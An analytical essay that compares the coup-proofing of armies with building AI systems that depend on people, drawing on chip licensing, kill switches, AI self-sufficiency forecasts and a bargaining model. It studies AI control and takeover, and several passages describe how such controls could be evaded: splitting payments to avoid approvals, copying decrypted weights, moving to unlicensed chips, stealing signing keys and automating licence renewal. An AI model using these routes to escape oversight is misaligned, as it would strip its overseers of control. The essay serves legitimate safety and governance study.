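# Keeping capable AI dependent on people: what the control of armies suggests about its stability and cost

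## The problem of the strong guardian, in armies and in AI

The guardianship dilemma is the old problem that a force strong enough to protect a ruler from foreign enemies and rebels is also strong enough to overthrow the ruler. A ruler who keeps the soldiers weak is safe from them but exposed to those other enemies. Machiavelli made the point about mercenary captains in *The Prince*, where he argued that able captains pursue their own greatness, at their employer's expense if need be, and that poor ones ruin him anyway. Feaver (2025), in *Right or Wrong?*, calls the dilemma the central concern of the theory of civil-military relations, which studies how governments and their armies deal with each other.

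Rulers have good reason to fear coups. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) cites a count in which coups caused more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002. A few countries, including Costa Rica, avoid the danger by having no army, but most cannot safely do without one. McMahon and Slantchev think the dilemma is less severe than it appears. Officers who seize power must then face the country's foreign enemies, so a grave outside threat can keep them loyal, provided the ruler knows how grave it is.

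A guardian can also fail its ruler without a coup. Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, points out that an army can stand aside while a rebellion or popular uprising brings the ruler down. Paine argues that this is the main reason dictators fear competent armies, which often survive a change of regime intact and so have little motive to save the old one.

The same problem arises for an AI system that is useful because it is capable. Suppose a delivery company hands its logistics to an AI that plans routes, books lorries and warehouse space, reorders stock and pays the carriers. The system does this well because it has access to the company's accounts and booking systems and can find ways round unforeseen obstacles. The same access and skill would let it pay the wrong people, copy its own software to rented servers, or carry on after the managers told it to stop. A weaker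 system would be safer but would lose more parcels. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes the ability to act directly on connected systems as the important difference between AI agents and earlier generative AI.

Paine's second kind of disloyalty has a parallel here too. The International AI Safety Report, quoted in *Signals in the Noise* (2026), defines loss of control as AI operating "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control", which brings to mind a system that has broken free. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can also lose control without any AI gaining it, if the AI causes enough disruption. For example, if a logistics system stops work in the busiest week of the year and the company has no other way to move its goods, the managers are helpless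 even though the system has not seized control of anything.

Rulers have often answered the dilemma by making the army unable to function without them. Some people hope that AI will likewise keep cooperating with people if it needs what they supply. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, traces versions of this hope to economists, heads of AI companies and legal scholars, and argues against it. The need can be natural, meaning that nobody designed it, as with AI's present need for human workers in mines, chip factories and power plants. In engineered dependence, people create the need on purpose by building the system so that it cannot keep working without something they can withhold.

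### What dependence means

The standard definition of dependence comes from the sociologist Richard Emerson's *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962). It describes two parties, A and B, each a person or a group. B depends more on A the more B wants what A can grant or deny, and less the more easily B can get it elsewhere. Expense counts too, so a substitute that costs ten times as much hardly reduces dependence. Emerson specifies only the direction of the two effects and leaves the exact formula to be settled by observation.

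Power then follows from dependence. Emerson defines A's power over B as the amount of resistance on B's part that A could overcome, and sets it equal to B's dependence on A:

Pab = Dba, and in the other direction Pba = Dab.

A delivery company's logistics AI depends heavily on the company if its work needs a lot of computing time and only the company can provide it. If the AI has a payment card and an account with a second data centre, it depends on the company less, even though it needs as much computing time as before.

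The definition refers to what a machine wants only in a limited sense. Mohseni infers an AI's preferences from what it reliably does and makes no claim about its inner states. Emerson drew on research into small groups of people, so applying his idea to software stretches it, but doing so shows a distinction that is easy to miss with people. Withholding a supply can disable a system, while the prospect of withholding it can change the system's behavior, and only the second is power in Emerson's sense. If a logistics AI were wholly indifferent to whether it kept running, the company could still halt it by cutting off its computing time. Threatening to do so would not influence the system, because there would be nothing it was trying to keep.

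On this account, power belongs to a relation and not to either party, so the company's hold over its AI also depends on how badly the company needs the AI. Emerson calls the difference between each side's power over the other, Pab minus Pba, the power advantage. A company that has dismissed its human planners may have no such advantage, even if the system cannot run without the company's servers, because cutting off the system would stop every lorry. Power is also a potential that shows only when one side makes a demand that the other resists, so managers can learn very little from five years of smooth deliveries about how much power they have.

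### Off switches, oversight and alignment

An off switch works if somebody decides to use it and the signal arrives. With engineered dependence, the system stops unless somebody acts to keep it going. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a version for AI chips called offline licensing. A cryptographic key unlocks a fixed amount of computation. Once the chip has used that amount, the licence expires, and the chip shuts down or runs at reduced capacity until its operator obtains a new licence.

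Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, notes that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips that are in an unknown place, shielded and disconnected from the internet. Petrie's design therefore builds thousands of copies of a "deadman's switch" into the chip. Each copy keeps a counter that starts at zero when the power comes on, rises with every valid licence and falls with every authorised operation. While the counter is at zero, the switch blocks the part of the chip it controls.

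The terminology here is muddled. Petrie calls the design an off-switch, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls offline licensing a pause button. Neither name is wrong, since whoever can refuse to renew a licence can stop the machine. But a licence also stops the machine when nobody acts. If the company's managers are asleep or locked out of their accounts, the logistics AI and the lorries stop when the licence lapses, whereas with an off-switch they would keep running.

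A manager who does not know that anything is wrong will leave the switch alone and renew the licence, so neither device helps. Knowing requires oversight, which in the narrow sense means seeing what the system does. The company might read every order and message its AI sends but be unable to stop any of them, or it might hold the only key to the servers but not know what runs on them. Many writers use the word more broadly, to cover restraint as well as seeing. In one definition cited in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, for example, human oversight fails to "constrain" an AI. Casper and colleagues, however, list interruptibility and human oversight as separate principles among their ten for managing AI agents.

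An aligned system tries to achieve what people want. Mohseni gives alignment and independence each a number from 0 to 1. Independence is the fraction of its full output that the AI could still produce if people stopped cooperating. A logistics AI with an independence of 0.3 could still do three-tenths of its work if the staff walked out. Alignment is the weight the AI gives to people's welfare relative to its own goal. At zero, the AI lets people have resources only in exchange for what they provide.

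The model allows any combination of dependence and alignment, and very different combinations can produce the same behaviour. A fully dependent, wholly unaligned AI may deliver every parcel because it needs the next licence, while a fully independent, aligned one delivers them because the company wants them delivered. They behave differently only when the licence stops mattering. Mohseni concludes that dependence is no substitute for alignment as AI becomes more capable. This conclusion assumes that independence rises with capability, which Mohseni defends but does not derive from the model. The model also allows people a second source of leverage, the losses they can impose on the AI if cooperation fails, and an off switch arguably belongs in that category.

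### What rulers do about it

Coup-proofing is the name for the measures a regime takes to prevent its own armed forces from seizing power. The classic description is that of Quinlivan (1999), in *Coup-Proofing*, which covers Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria. Plotters attempted fifty-five coups in Arab states between 1949 and 1980, and half succeeded. Syria alone had fifteen successful ones between 1949 and 1970. Then they stopped: Hafez al-Asad, who took Syria in 1970, and Saddam Hussein, president of Iraq from 1979, both still ruled when Quinlivan wrote. Quinlivan credits five things that the three regimes had in common:

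- they filled the posts that matter most in a coup through family, ethnic and religious loyalties;
- they kept an armed force parallel to the regular army;
- they ran several security agencies with overlapping duties, which watched the army and one another;
- they fostered technical expertness in the regular army;
- they found the money to pay for it all.

The survival of three regimes doesn't prove that these measures saved them, since the cases don't show how often rulers who did the same fell. The list has still held up well as a catalogue of what rulers do, and its items work in quite different ways.

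Of the measures Quinlivan describes, money most resembles dependence. He includes it because guards and informers are expensive, but in his cases it also made people dependent on the regime. The Saudi and Iraqi states received oil revenue from abroad and passed it on as subsidies and privileges, until people felt that whatever they had was a gift from the regime. Syria had less oil and used import licences, which were lucrative and easy for the state to control. These cases closely fit Emerson's two conditions, since the recipients wanted the money badly and had nowhere else to get it. Quinlivan mentions control of physical supplies only in passing, when he notes that the Saudi air force commonly restricts fuel, and so range, on training flights. Iraq's security services were dependent in a grimmer way. Because they had taken part in the regime's crimes, they could not change sides after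 a coup, so their survival depended on Saddam Hussein's.

The parallel force and the overlapping agencies are forms of rivalry. A parallel force has to be able to fight disloyal units near the capital, but not to win a civil war, and it should report to the ruler through some channel other than the defence ministry. Iraq had no rival agency in June 1973, when the chief of its only security agency came close to overthrowing the government, and it set up more agencies afterwards. Quinlivan likens the result to a market in which many sellers of security face a single buyer. In Emerson's equations, controlling supply, for example by rationing fuel, widens the ruler's power advantage by making the army more dependent on the ruler. A second army widens it by making the ruler less dependent on the first.

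Special loyalties and expertness are neither. Choosing kinsmen and co-religionists is mainly a way of finding people who already want the regime to last, which makes it the nearest thing in the list to alignment. It is not pure alignment because, as McMahon and Slantchev note, rulers pick people who profit from the status quo and so have something to lose. Quinlivan argues that expertness makes plotting harder, although better officers would seem to make better plotters. Trained officers assume that they may have to defeat the parallel force, so they want several times its strength, which means more units, more conspirators and more messages for the security agencies to intercept. This argument applies only where there is a parallel force.

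Sudduth (2016), in *Coup-Proofing and Civil War*, uses the term more narrowly, for measures that reduce an army's *ability* to organise a coup. This includes purges, frequent rotation of commanders and limits on communication between branches, but excludes buying the army's goodwill, because an army with more resources is better placed to stage a coup. The objection is stronger for AI than for armies. Soldiers can spend a bonus on houses, but if the company rewards its logistics system's good behaviour with computing time, the reward also makes the system more capable.

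| Military measure | How it works | Nearest counterpart for the logistics AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted kin and co-religionists in key posts | Neither dependence nor rivalry; close to alignment | At the payment system, only models with the best record in alignment tests |
| Parallel armed force | Rivalry | A separately built AI that can block the first one's orders |
| Overlapping security agencies | Rivalry, with oversight | Several monitoring systems, each reporting directly to managers |
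| Expertness in the regular army | Neither | A system able to see that defiance would fail (a loose match) |
| Subsidies and import licences | Dependence | A computing budget that only the company can renew |
| Restricted fuel | Dependence | Chip licences that expire after a set amount of work |
| Rotation and limits on communication | Neither; reduces ability | Frequent restarts without stored memory; no messages between agents |

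The first question about any of these arrangements, and about dependence above all, is whether it is stable. Emerson thought that unbalanced relations are generally unstable, because when the stronger side uses its power, it sets off changes that reduce that power. The weaker side may come to want less of what the stronger side holds, or find another source. The stronger side may come to value what the weaker side provides more highly, or lose its own alternatives. In the delivery company, a new version of the AI might do the same work with a tenth of the computing, or the AI might gain access to another firm's servers. Meanwhile, the company sends more of its business through the AI each year and does not replace the planners who retire. The managers make these last two changes for ordinary commercial reasons, so they require no scheming by the AI.

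Quinlivan found that the measures that protected the three regimes also reduced the military power they could use. Syria, for example, entered the 1973 war with its newest tanks held back from the divisions that led the assault. The company with a licensed, monitored and rationed AI faces the same kind of trade-off, because the restrictions make parcels late. It has to decide how much of the system's usefulness to give up to keep control of it.

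## What AI systems need from people, by nature and by design

The delivery company's AI needs servers, which cannot run without thousands of people outside the company. Power-station crews keep the grid going, and other workers make and install replacement parts. The graphics processors (GPUs) that do most AI computing last about five to seven years, according to the research group AI Impacts. Replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains in existence. Only a few firms, scattered across the world, can carry out each step. Their engineers teach much of the work by apprenticeship because nobody has written it down.

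The chip factories have suppliers too. In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, lists the jobs that robots would have to take over: mining high-purity quartz, turning it into silicon wafers, etching the wafers into chips, putting up buildings to house the chips and building new power stations to run them.

Losing these supplies would affect AI systems at very different speeds. If the power-station crews walked out, a data centre would switch to its batteries and generators and then stop. If the chip factories closed, almost nothing would happen at first. A data centre whose GPUs last six years and are evenly spread in age would lose about a sixth of them each year. A fast-growing one would lose a smaller share at first because most of its chips are new.

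AI Impacts concludes that an AI which suddenly killed everyone would probably doom itself. It might hope to learn the skills it lacked afterwards, but its survival would then depend on abilities it had never tested. If it practised first, people could notice, since a chip factory is much harder to hide than an intention to deceive. It could also try to persuade or force people to work for it, but it would need a great many workers in many countries. This argument assumes that the AI has long-term goals, because without them it would have no reason to care about its own survival. One reader commented that the piece overstates the difficulties because it never tries to solve them from the AI's side.

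Even if the argument is right, it applies only to sudden extermination. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take control of the world and keep it while people still did essential physical work for them.

### When the need for people might end

Cotra calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human died. The population includes the chips, factories, power plants and robots as well as the software. It is not self-sufficient if people still run the power stations, even if AI could run them. Cotra expects the AI industry to automate itself within a couple of years of becoming able to.

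A later post in Planned Obsolescence defines three milestones toward AI's independence from people, which apply to any sector of the economy. A sector reaches "adequacy" when taking away all the people would cut its output by less than 100%. At "parity", taking away the AIs would do more damage than taking away the people. At "supremacy", output would rise if the people left, as it would in chess, where a human partner now only slows a computer down. Mohseni's independence score first rises above zero at adequacy, while supremacy lies beyond the top of the scale. Cotra thinks every major sector is still at zero, and that AI research will rise above zero well before chips and power do.

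In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree by decades about when AI will be able to do without people. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee, a journalist who has long covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, puts the chance at less than 10% within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

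Lee and Cotra first disagree about robot hands. Lee points out that dancing is fairly easy for robots, but picking up an object without crushing it is hard, because the human hand has many touch sensors that engineers cannot yet match. Cotra suspects that today's humanoid robots are limited more by their brains than by their bodies, and would like to know whether anyone could build a great hand for $100 million. If someone could, the only obstacle is cost. Hands may not be their deepest disagreement, though, since Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could do most jobs if people redesigned machines with bigger knobs.

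Repair matters more to Lee's case. A prototype that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a charge and breaks down after a few days cannot replace a human body that works for decades. Lee reported on a pavement delivery robot that seemed ready to spread everywhere, but six years later it had not. Lee thinks it would take another ten to twenty years to go from a humanoid prototype that matched a person to 100 million or a billion robots.

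Cotra asks whether, once good robots exist and output doubles every year, one should simply project that growth forward. Factories that made 10,000 robots in the first year and doubled output annually would have made about ten million after ten years, and a hundred million some three years later. But these totals count robots built, and if an elbow motor wears out every week, far fewer are working at any one time. Lee also doubts that this growth has begun, since the humanoids now on sale are not good enough to count.

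To illustrate the importance of tacit knowledge, Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes but the machines and textbooks remain. The rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on this work by then, because automating it is profitable, and that a more intelligent AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee is unsure that automating the work would be so profitable, since factories have probably automated most of their routine work already, but agrees that building more factories would be.

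The last disagreement is about how many people an AI population would need. Cotra proposes a weaker milestone, in which the AI population survives with the help of unskilled people who wear cameras and earpieces and do as the AI directs. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, if people would put up with it. Cotra suggests that a few thousand people might be enough, alongside millions of robots. Lee says it would take tens of millions of people, because many jobs include a last 1% that a robot cannot do, and those jobs are spread around the world. For example, if the AI needs ore from a particular mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine.

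If dependence is to keep AI cooperative, the number of people AI needs matters more than the date on which that number reaches zero. Cotra guesses that the current AI population needs tens of millions of people, and Lee does not dispute this. An AI could hardly bribe or coerce that many, but it might manage a few hundred, so the protection could be gone long before AI stops needing human workers altogether. Cotra would like someone to map the whole chain and count the people in it, but nobody has done so yet. Until then, both forecasts rest largely on judgement, Lee's about how slowly machines have spread in the past and Cotra's about how much more intelligent AI will become.

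### Signatures, missing skills, keys and tokens

Another drawback of natural dependence is that no particular person controls it. A power-station engineer who distrusts the company's AI can resign, but the station will keep running. With engineered dependence, people choose what the system will lack and who will hold it.

When an AI system needs something from people, how much control that gives them depends on how soon losing it would affect the system and whether the system can stockpile it, get it from someone else, or steal or forge it.

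The simplest arrangement is to require a second signature. The delivery company could let its AI prepare any payment but require a manager to approve those above £10,000, as many firms do with staff. A manager's refusal would block the payment at once, but the AI would continue routing lorries. The AI could get round the rule by splitting a £30,000 bill into four, or by using an account at a bank that doesn't require approval. It might not need to do either if the manager approves a hundred requests a day without reading them.

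Developers can also leave a skill out. They choose what a model learns from, so they could omit, for instance, the details of chip manufacture, and then nobody has to decide to withhold the skill later. But the AI might still learn it from a textbook, a hired engineer or another model, and people cannot take it back after that. By AI Impacts' argument about practice, even a robot with perfect hands would have to learn the work, and people might see it learning. Cotra's argument, however, implies that omitting a skill helps less as AI gets better at picking up new tasks. The skills that would make AI self-sufficient are also among those that companies most want to teach it.

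A company can encrypt the model itself, which is a very large file of numbers called weights. If a manager holds the key, nobody can start the model without the manager. Once the model is running, however, its weights are in the machine's working memory in readable form, so refusing to provide the key has no effect until the next restart. Anyone who copies the readable weights never needs the key again. Encrypting the notes an AI keeps between tasks gives the manager more control, because the AI needs the key each time it opens them, but it could still copy whatever it had read.

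Dronic (2017), in *A path to AI*, proposes a much more ambitious version, in which an AI would need a constant stream of personal data as a brain needs oxygen. Each person would encrypt their own records and hold the key. Dronic sees three ways for the AI to get the data: renting the keys, seizing them or breaking the encryption. People would keep many keys offline, and some on paper, to guard against seizure. Dronic has no doubt that a superhuman AI could break the encryption, and so relies on spreading the data among millions of holders. If they noticed an attack, they would restore an earlier, safe copy of the system and cut off the newer one. The plan works only if the holders notice the attack and the AI always needs new data.

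Reward tokens, an idea of Carl Shulman's that the philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses, would make an AI depend on people by shaping what it wants. In a passage that Dronic quotes, each token is a secret number that serves as the key to a cipher. The builders generate the keys before they create the AI and build the ciphers into its goals, so that it values receiving the keys for their own sake. The AI can check that a key is genuine by testing whether it fits, but it cannot work one out. People could then release the keys slowly for as long as the AI behaved well.

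An AI that received no tokens would run exactly as well as before, so withholding them cannot stop it, and in that sense they are not engineered dependence. But tokens, unlike a chip licence, could influence an AI that does not care about being switched off, because it would still care about losing them. The difficulty is making the AI want tokens. Builders who could set an AI's desires that exactly might do better to give it good ones, although a key that fits a cipher is at least easier to define than human welfare. The list of keys also has to be stored somewhere, and the AI would want it more than anything else.

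### A data centre on thirty-day licences

Engineers have worked out chip licences in more detail than the other kinds. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version that needs only new firmware, the built-in software that starts and runs a chip. It is simpler than Petrie's later design, which has thousands of switches in the hardware. Each licence is a small file that contains an allowance of clock cycles (the ticks that pace a chip's work), the identity of one chip and a serial number. A regulator signs the file with a private key, and the chip checks the signature against a public key stored in its firmware.

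Suppose the delivery company's AI runs in a data centre with 10,000 such chips, each running at 1.7 billion cycles a second. A 30-day licence for one chip has to allow about 4.4 × 10¹⁵ cycles. (Petrie's sample licence, for 10¹⁵, would last about a week.) Every month the data centre sends the regulator a list of its chips, and the regulator returns a signed licence for each one. A chip accepts its licence only if the identity matches, the serial number is higher than any it has used before, the allowance is reasonable and the signature is valid. It then records the serial number and counts down the allowance as it works. At zero it stops and requests another licence.

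Now the regulator learns that the AI has been paying for servers that nobody ordered, and refuses to renew its chips. If all the chips were last renewed on the same day, they all stop together within a few hours to thirty days, or after fifteen days on average. If renewals are spread evenly over the month, about 333 chips stop each day, half have stopped after fifteen days and the last stops on day thirty. That is fast enough to deal with a smuggled chip or a slow dispute, but too slow for an emergency, which also requires an off switch.

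Spare licences lengthen the wait before a chip stops working. Petrie would like chips to hold several so that a late renewal does not interrupt honest users, but one spare per chip extends the wait from thirty days to sixty, and eleven would extend it to nearly a year. Petrie suggests that the regulator require a signed report from each chip, showing that it has used its earlier licences, before issuing more. The regulator could then limit each chip to one spare.

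Shorter licences would act faster, but the chip has to record which ones it has used in memory that nobody can reset to an earlier state. Petrie thinks current chips may have only tens or hundreds of bits of such memory to spare. If each licence uses one bit, a chip with a six-year life needs 73 bits for thirty-day licences, 313 for weekly ones and more than 2,000 for daily ones. Alternatively, the chip could send the regulator a fresh random request each time, which removes the need for this record but makes the system more complicated.

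Honest users suffer under this design whenever the power fails, because a chip loses the unused part of its licence when it switches off. A power cut on the third day would erase the remaining twenty-seven days' allowance on all 10,000 chips. Unless the users held spares, the lorries would have to wait until the regulator responded.

The AI could escape the licence by moving to chips outside the scheme, which at first would be nearly all chips. Petrie suggests that governments compel owners to update chips they already own, or that owners who refuse lose their warranty or easy access to future purchases. Any large stock of unlicensed chips, old or foreign, would be a second supplier in Emerson's sense and would weaken the regulator's hold.

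Anyone who has the regulator's private key can easily forge a licence, which is otherwise hard to do. The identity check prevents the data centre from using one licence on many chips, and the serial number prevents it from reusing a licence, but a stolen key defeats both. Petrie therefore suggests that several regulators sign each licence, or perhaps two-thirds of an approved group. The number of signatures required also affects how easily people can refuse. If three regulators must all sign, a thief needs three keys and any one regulator can stop the chips. If any two of the three are enough, a thief needs only two keys, and two regulators have to refuse in order to stop the chips.

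The chip maker's key needs as much protection, since whoever holds it can sign firmware that never checks for a licence. Petrie is less worried about physical attacks, because an attacker would have to repeat delicate work on thousands of chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, however, warns that well-resourced attackers might tamper with firmware controls.

The arrangement could also fail less visibly, through automation. Petrie notes that software could do most of the reporting and licence entry. If the company let its AI apply for the licences, and the regulator's computers approved any application that was in order, the chips would still need a licence every thirty days, but no person would be needed to obtain or grant it.

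| Kind | When refusal takes effect | Stockpiling | Other sources | Theft or forgery | Standing in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirty-day chip licence | Within 30 days, or 60 with a spare | Possible unless chips report what they have used | Chips outside the scheme | Hard without the signing keys | Detailed proposal |
| Encrypted weights | At the next restart | One readable copy is enough | Another model of similar ability | Theft of the key, or of a running copy | Encryption is routine; Dronic's scheme is a proposal |
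| Second signature | At once, for the acts it covers | Only through blanket approvals | Accounts that need no approval | Deceiving the signer | Ordinary business practice for staff |
| Reward tokens | When the AI expects no more of them | Little, if people release them slowly | None | Theft of the list | Thought experiment |
| Omitted skills | From the start | A skill once learnt stays learnt | Books, people, other models | Copying from a model that has them | A choice open to developers |

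### Where chip controls stand

In 2024 Petrie thought that firmware licensing could be in use within a year, because Nvidia's published description of its H100 suggested that the chip already had the necessary security features. American lawmakers have since moved towards something weaker. In 2025 Reuters reported that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who has designed chips, planned a bill directing regulators to write rules for tracking exported AI chips and for preventing unlicensed ones from starting up. The second set of rules would have been close to a chip-licence law.

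The Chip Security Act, which Foster introduced with a Republican colleague that May, is about tracking where chips are. House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists audits, certificates from the companies in control of the chips, and "ping-based" checks, in which a chip exchanges signals with a server at a known place. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign group's defence of the bill, quotes a clause that bars anyone from reading the bill as requiring a kill switch or anything else that hinders a chip's working.

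By July 2026 the bill was one of three chip bills due to be added to the Senate's annual defence bill, according to a news report posted by Senator Banks's office (*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). Negotiators were still working on it in mid-November. Rehman points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the bill would act slowly. In the version that a House committee passed in March, the first location checks become compulsory a year after enactment, and any stronger mechanisms might take about four years.

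The technology is probably not the obstacle. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking rules "potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that, according to Foster, Nvidia's staff privately told him the opposite but put nothing in writing. *Tracking AI Chips*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that location checks are affordable but have serious shortcomings that have received too little attention.

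Nvidia publicly objects in principle to any built-in means of disabling a chip. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that such controls would help hackers, because one flaw could shut down hospitals, traffic systems and everything else that uses the chips. The company cites the Clipper Chip of 1993, an American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers soon found serious flaws. Much of this argument is aimed at secret controls, whereas an owner would know about a licence. The worry about a single point of failure does apply to licences, because a thief with the regulator's key could issue them and an attacker who disabled the regulator could stop every chip that depended on it.

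Buyers also object to chips that others could disable. Fortune (2025) reported that Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in the summer of 2025 over claims that it could track and remotely disable its chips. The dispute threatened sales of the H20, which Nvidia sells in China. Customers who fear that a foreign party could shut off their chips have a reason to buy elsewhere, and their purchases fund the unlicensed chips that would weaken the scheme.

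Off switches have advanced further than licences. In September 2026 Nvidia announced Sentry, which can quarantine an AI agent within milliseconds of the agent crossing a security boundary, according to *Nvidia builds hardware 'kill switch' to stop AI agents that go rogue* (Lacsina, 2026). Sentry acts on the agent and not the chip, so it does not contradict the company's earlier position. A bipartisan US bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order that models costing $100 million or more to train be slowed or shut down, with fines of up to $20 million a day, according to *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026).

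Such an order has to reach someone who can carry it out. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, in *AI Kill Switches*, explain that people can cut off an AI at many levels, from a single chip or network address to a whole data centre, and that different organisations control each level. Officials must first find out where the trouble comes from, which shutoff would stop it with the least damage, and whom to call. If an agent has escaped without its developer noticing, they may need several shutoffs at once.

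## When dependence gives people bargaining power

Being able to stop an AI gives people something to bargain with. How much they can get for it depends on how well each side would do if cooperation ended. Mohseni models this with two parties, the human population and the AI population, who divide the world's resources. The model assumes only that their aims can differ, that each can affect how the other fares, and that the division reflects what each would have if they stopped cooperating, so it applies even if they never negotiate.

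### One unit of resources

The resources, which one can think of as land, energy and materials, add up to one unit. People get a share x of it and the AI gets the rest. People's payoff is

1 − e^(−sx),

where s is the productivity of resources in human hands. The curve rises steeply and then flattens, so the first tenth of the resources is worth far more to people than the last. Before AI, people have everything (x = 1) and s is 1, which gives them a payoff of about 0.63. AI raises s. If it makes resources four times as productive, people reach 0.63 again with only a quarter of the resources, because 4 × 1/4 = 1. In general, the share they need in order to be as well off as before is 1/s.

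An AI that does not care about people has a payoff equal to the output it produces towards its own goal. Its capability, k, is the output it gets from one unit of resources. It works at full productivity as long as people receive a sustaining share, enough to keep human labour, institutions and infrastructure going. If they receive less, its productivity falls to the fraction it can manage without them, which is its independence, θ:

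- output = k(1 − x) if people get at least the sustaining share;
- output = θk(1 − x) if they get less.

An AI with an independence of 0.6 that took everything would therefore produce 0.6k.

In the model, people's disagreement point is what they would end up with if bargaining failed. It is lower than what they had before AI if they lose anything in the breakdown. They could lose out without a war, for example if an AI outbid them for land and energy. If they would lose half their old payoff, their disagreement point is 0.32. Bargaining guarantees them only that much, so they might sensibly accept a peaceful deal that leaves them worse off than if nobody had ever built AI. Mohseni uses "mutualism" as biologists do, only for relationships in which both sides do better than they would without each other.

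### How much dependence is enough

Mohseni's first result gives the condition under which exchange alone can benefit both sides. If the AI takes everything and works alone, it produces θk. If it leaves people a share x that keeps them working, it produces (1 − x)k. It gains from the arrangement only if x is less than 1 − θ, which is the fraction of its full output that people's cooperation adds. People, meanwhile, must get more than 1/s to be better off than before, and at least the sustaining share to go on working. A deal that benefits both sides therefore exists only if

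θ < 1 − (the larger of 1/s and the sustaining share).

Suppose again that s is 4, so people need 0.25 of the resources, and that the sustaining share is 0.1. The larger of these shares is 0.25, so exchange fails once independence reaches 0.75. At an independence of 0.6, an AI that leaves people 0.3 of the resources produces 0.7k, more than the 0.6k it would produce alone, and people's payoff rises to about 0.70. At an independence of 0.8, an AI that left people even 0.25 of the resources would produce 0.75k, less than the 0.8k it could produce alone.

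In this part of the model, the condition does not depend on the AI's capability, k, because k multiplies both sides of the comparison. If an AI that needs power-station crews becomes a thousand times more capable, it produces a thousand times more both with their help and without it, so the share it is willing to give up stays the same.

People's other source of leverage is the damage they could do to the AI if bargaining failed. Mohseni measures this as a fraction of the AI's full output. At an independence of 0.8, a cost of conflict of 0.1 reduces what the AI can expect if bargaining fails to 0.7k. The AI will then give up anything less than 0.3, and people need only 0.25, so a deal that leaves people better off than before is possible again. Mohseni does not count this as mutualism, because the AI would do even better if there were no people to threaten it.

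| Independence | Cost of conflict for the AI | The AI gives up less than | Enough for people, who need more than 0.25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 | Yes |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | No |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | No |
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.30 | Yes |
| 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 | No |
| 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 | Yes, through the threat alone |

Capability does matter to threats, because a fixed amount of damage is a smaller share of a more capable AI's output. Suppose people could destroy ten units of output. An AI that can produce a hundred units would lose 0.1 of its output. One that can produce a thousand would lose only 0.01, and with an independence of 0.8 it will give up less than 0.21, which is too little. Threats that scale with the AI avoid this problem. An off switch that reliably stopped a tenth of all AI chips would remove a tenth of the output however good the chips had become.

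### Needed but badly paid

The first result shows when a good deal for people exists, but not whether they get it. That depends on bargaining power, p, a number between 0 and 1 that covers advantages such as patience, speed and the ability to commit to a position. The model assumes that the parties settle on the share that maximises

(people's gain)^(1−p) × (the AI's gain)^p,

where each side measures its gain from its own disagreement point. The mathematician John Nash proposed the version with equal powers in 1950.

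Suppose an AI depends on people completely (an independence of 0), people would lose half their old payoff in a breakdown, and the other numbers stay as before. With equal bargaining power, people get about 40% of the resources and a payoff of 0.80, up from 0.63 before AI. As the AI's bargaining power approaches 1, however, people get only enough to keep them working or to keep them from walking away, whichever is more. Here the sustaining share of 0.1 gives them a payoff of 0.33, slightly more than the 0.32 they would have after a breakdown. That is about half of what they had before AI, even though the AI can produce nothing without them.

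This is Mohseni's second result, and it makes people's alternatives as important as the AI's needs. If people would lose only a fifth of their old payoff in a breakdown, the same AI would have to leave them about 18% of the resources. If they would lose nothing, no bargain could leave them worse off than before. This is why the delivery company weakens its bargaining position when it dismisses its planners.

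Mohseni also solved the model for 16,384 combinations of its parameters. The first result's condition held in 62% of them, but exchange left people better off in only 37%. The AI's bargaining power accounted for the difference. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose and are not probabilities. In a separate example, in which independence, bargaining power and the human cost of conflict all rise together, exchange stopped benefiting people when independence reached about 0.34. Under the first result's condition, the limit would have been 0.67.

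Engineered dependence therefore looks weaker. A workforce that mines ore and runs power stations has to eat, travel and raise children, so its sustaining share may be substantial, while a regulator who issues chip licences needs only an office and a few computers. If an AI depended on people only for licences, it could be unable to operate without them and still, by bargaining hard enough, leave most people with no more than their disagreement point.

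It is less clear that a dependent AI would bargain so hard. Bargaining power is a free parameter in the model, and Mohseni assumes that it rises with capability. But if power-station crews went on strike and cut off a data centre, it would probably stop running before the crews ran out of savings. The AI might be brilliant at negotiation and still be less able to hold out for a better deal.

### The case for lasting mutual need

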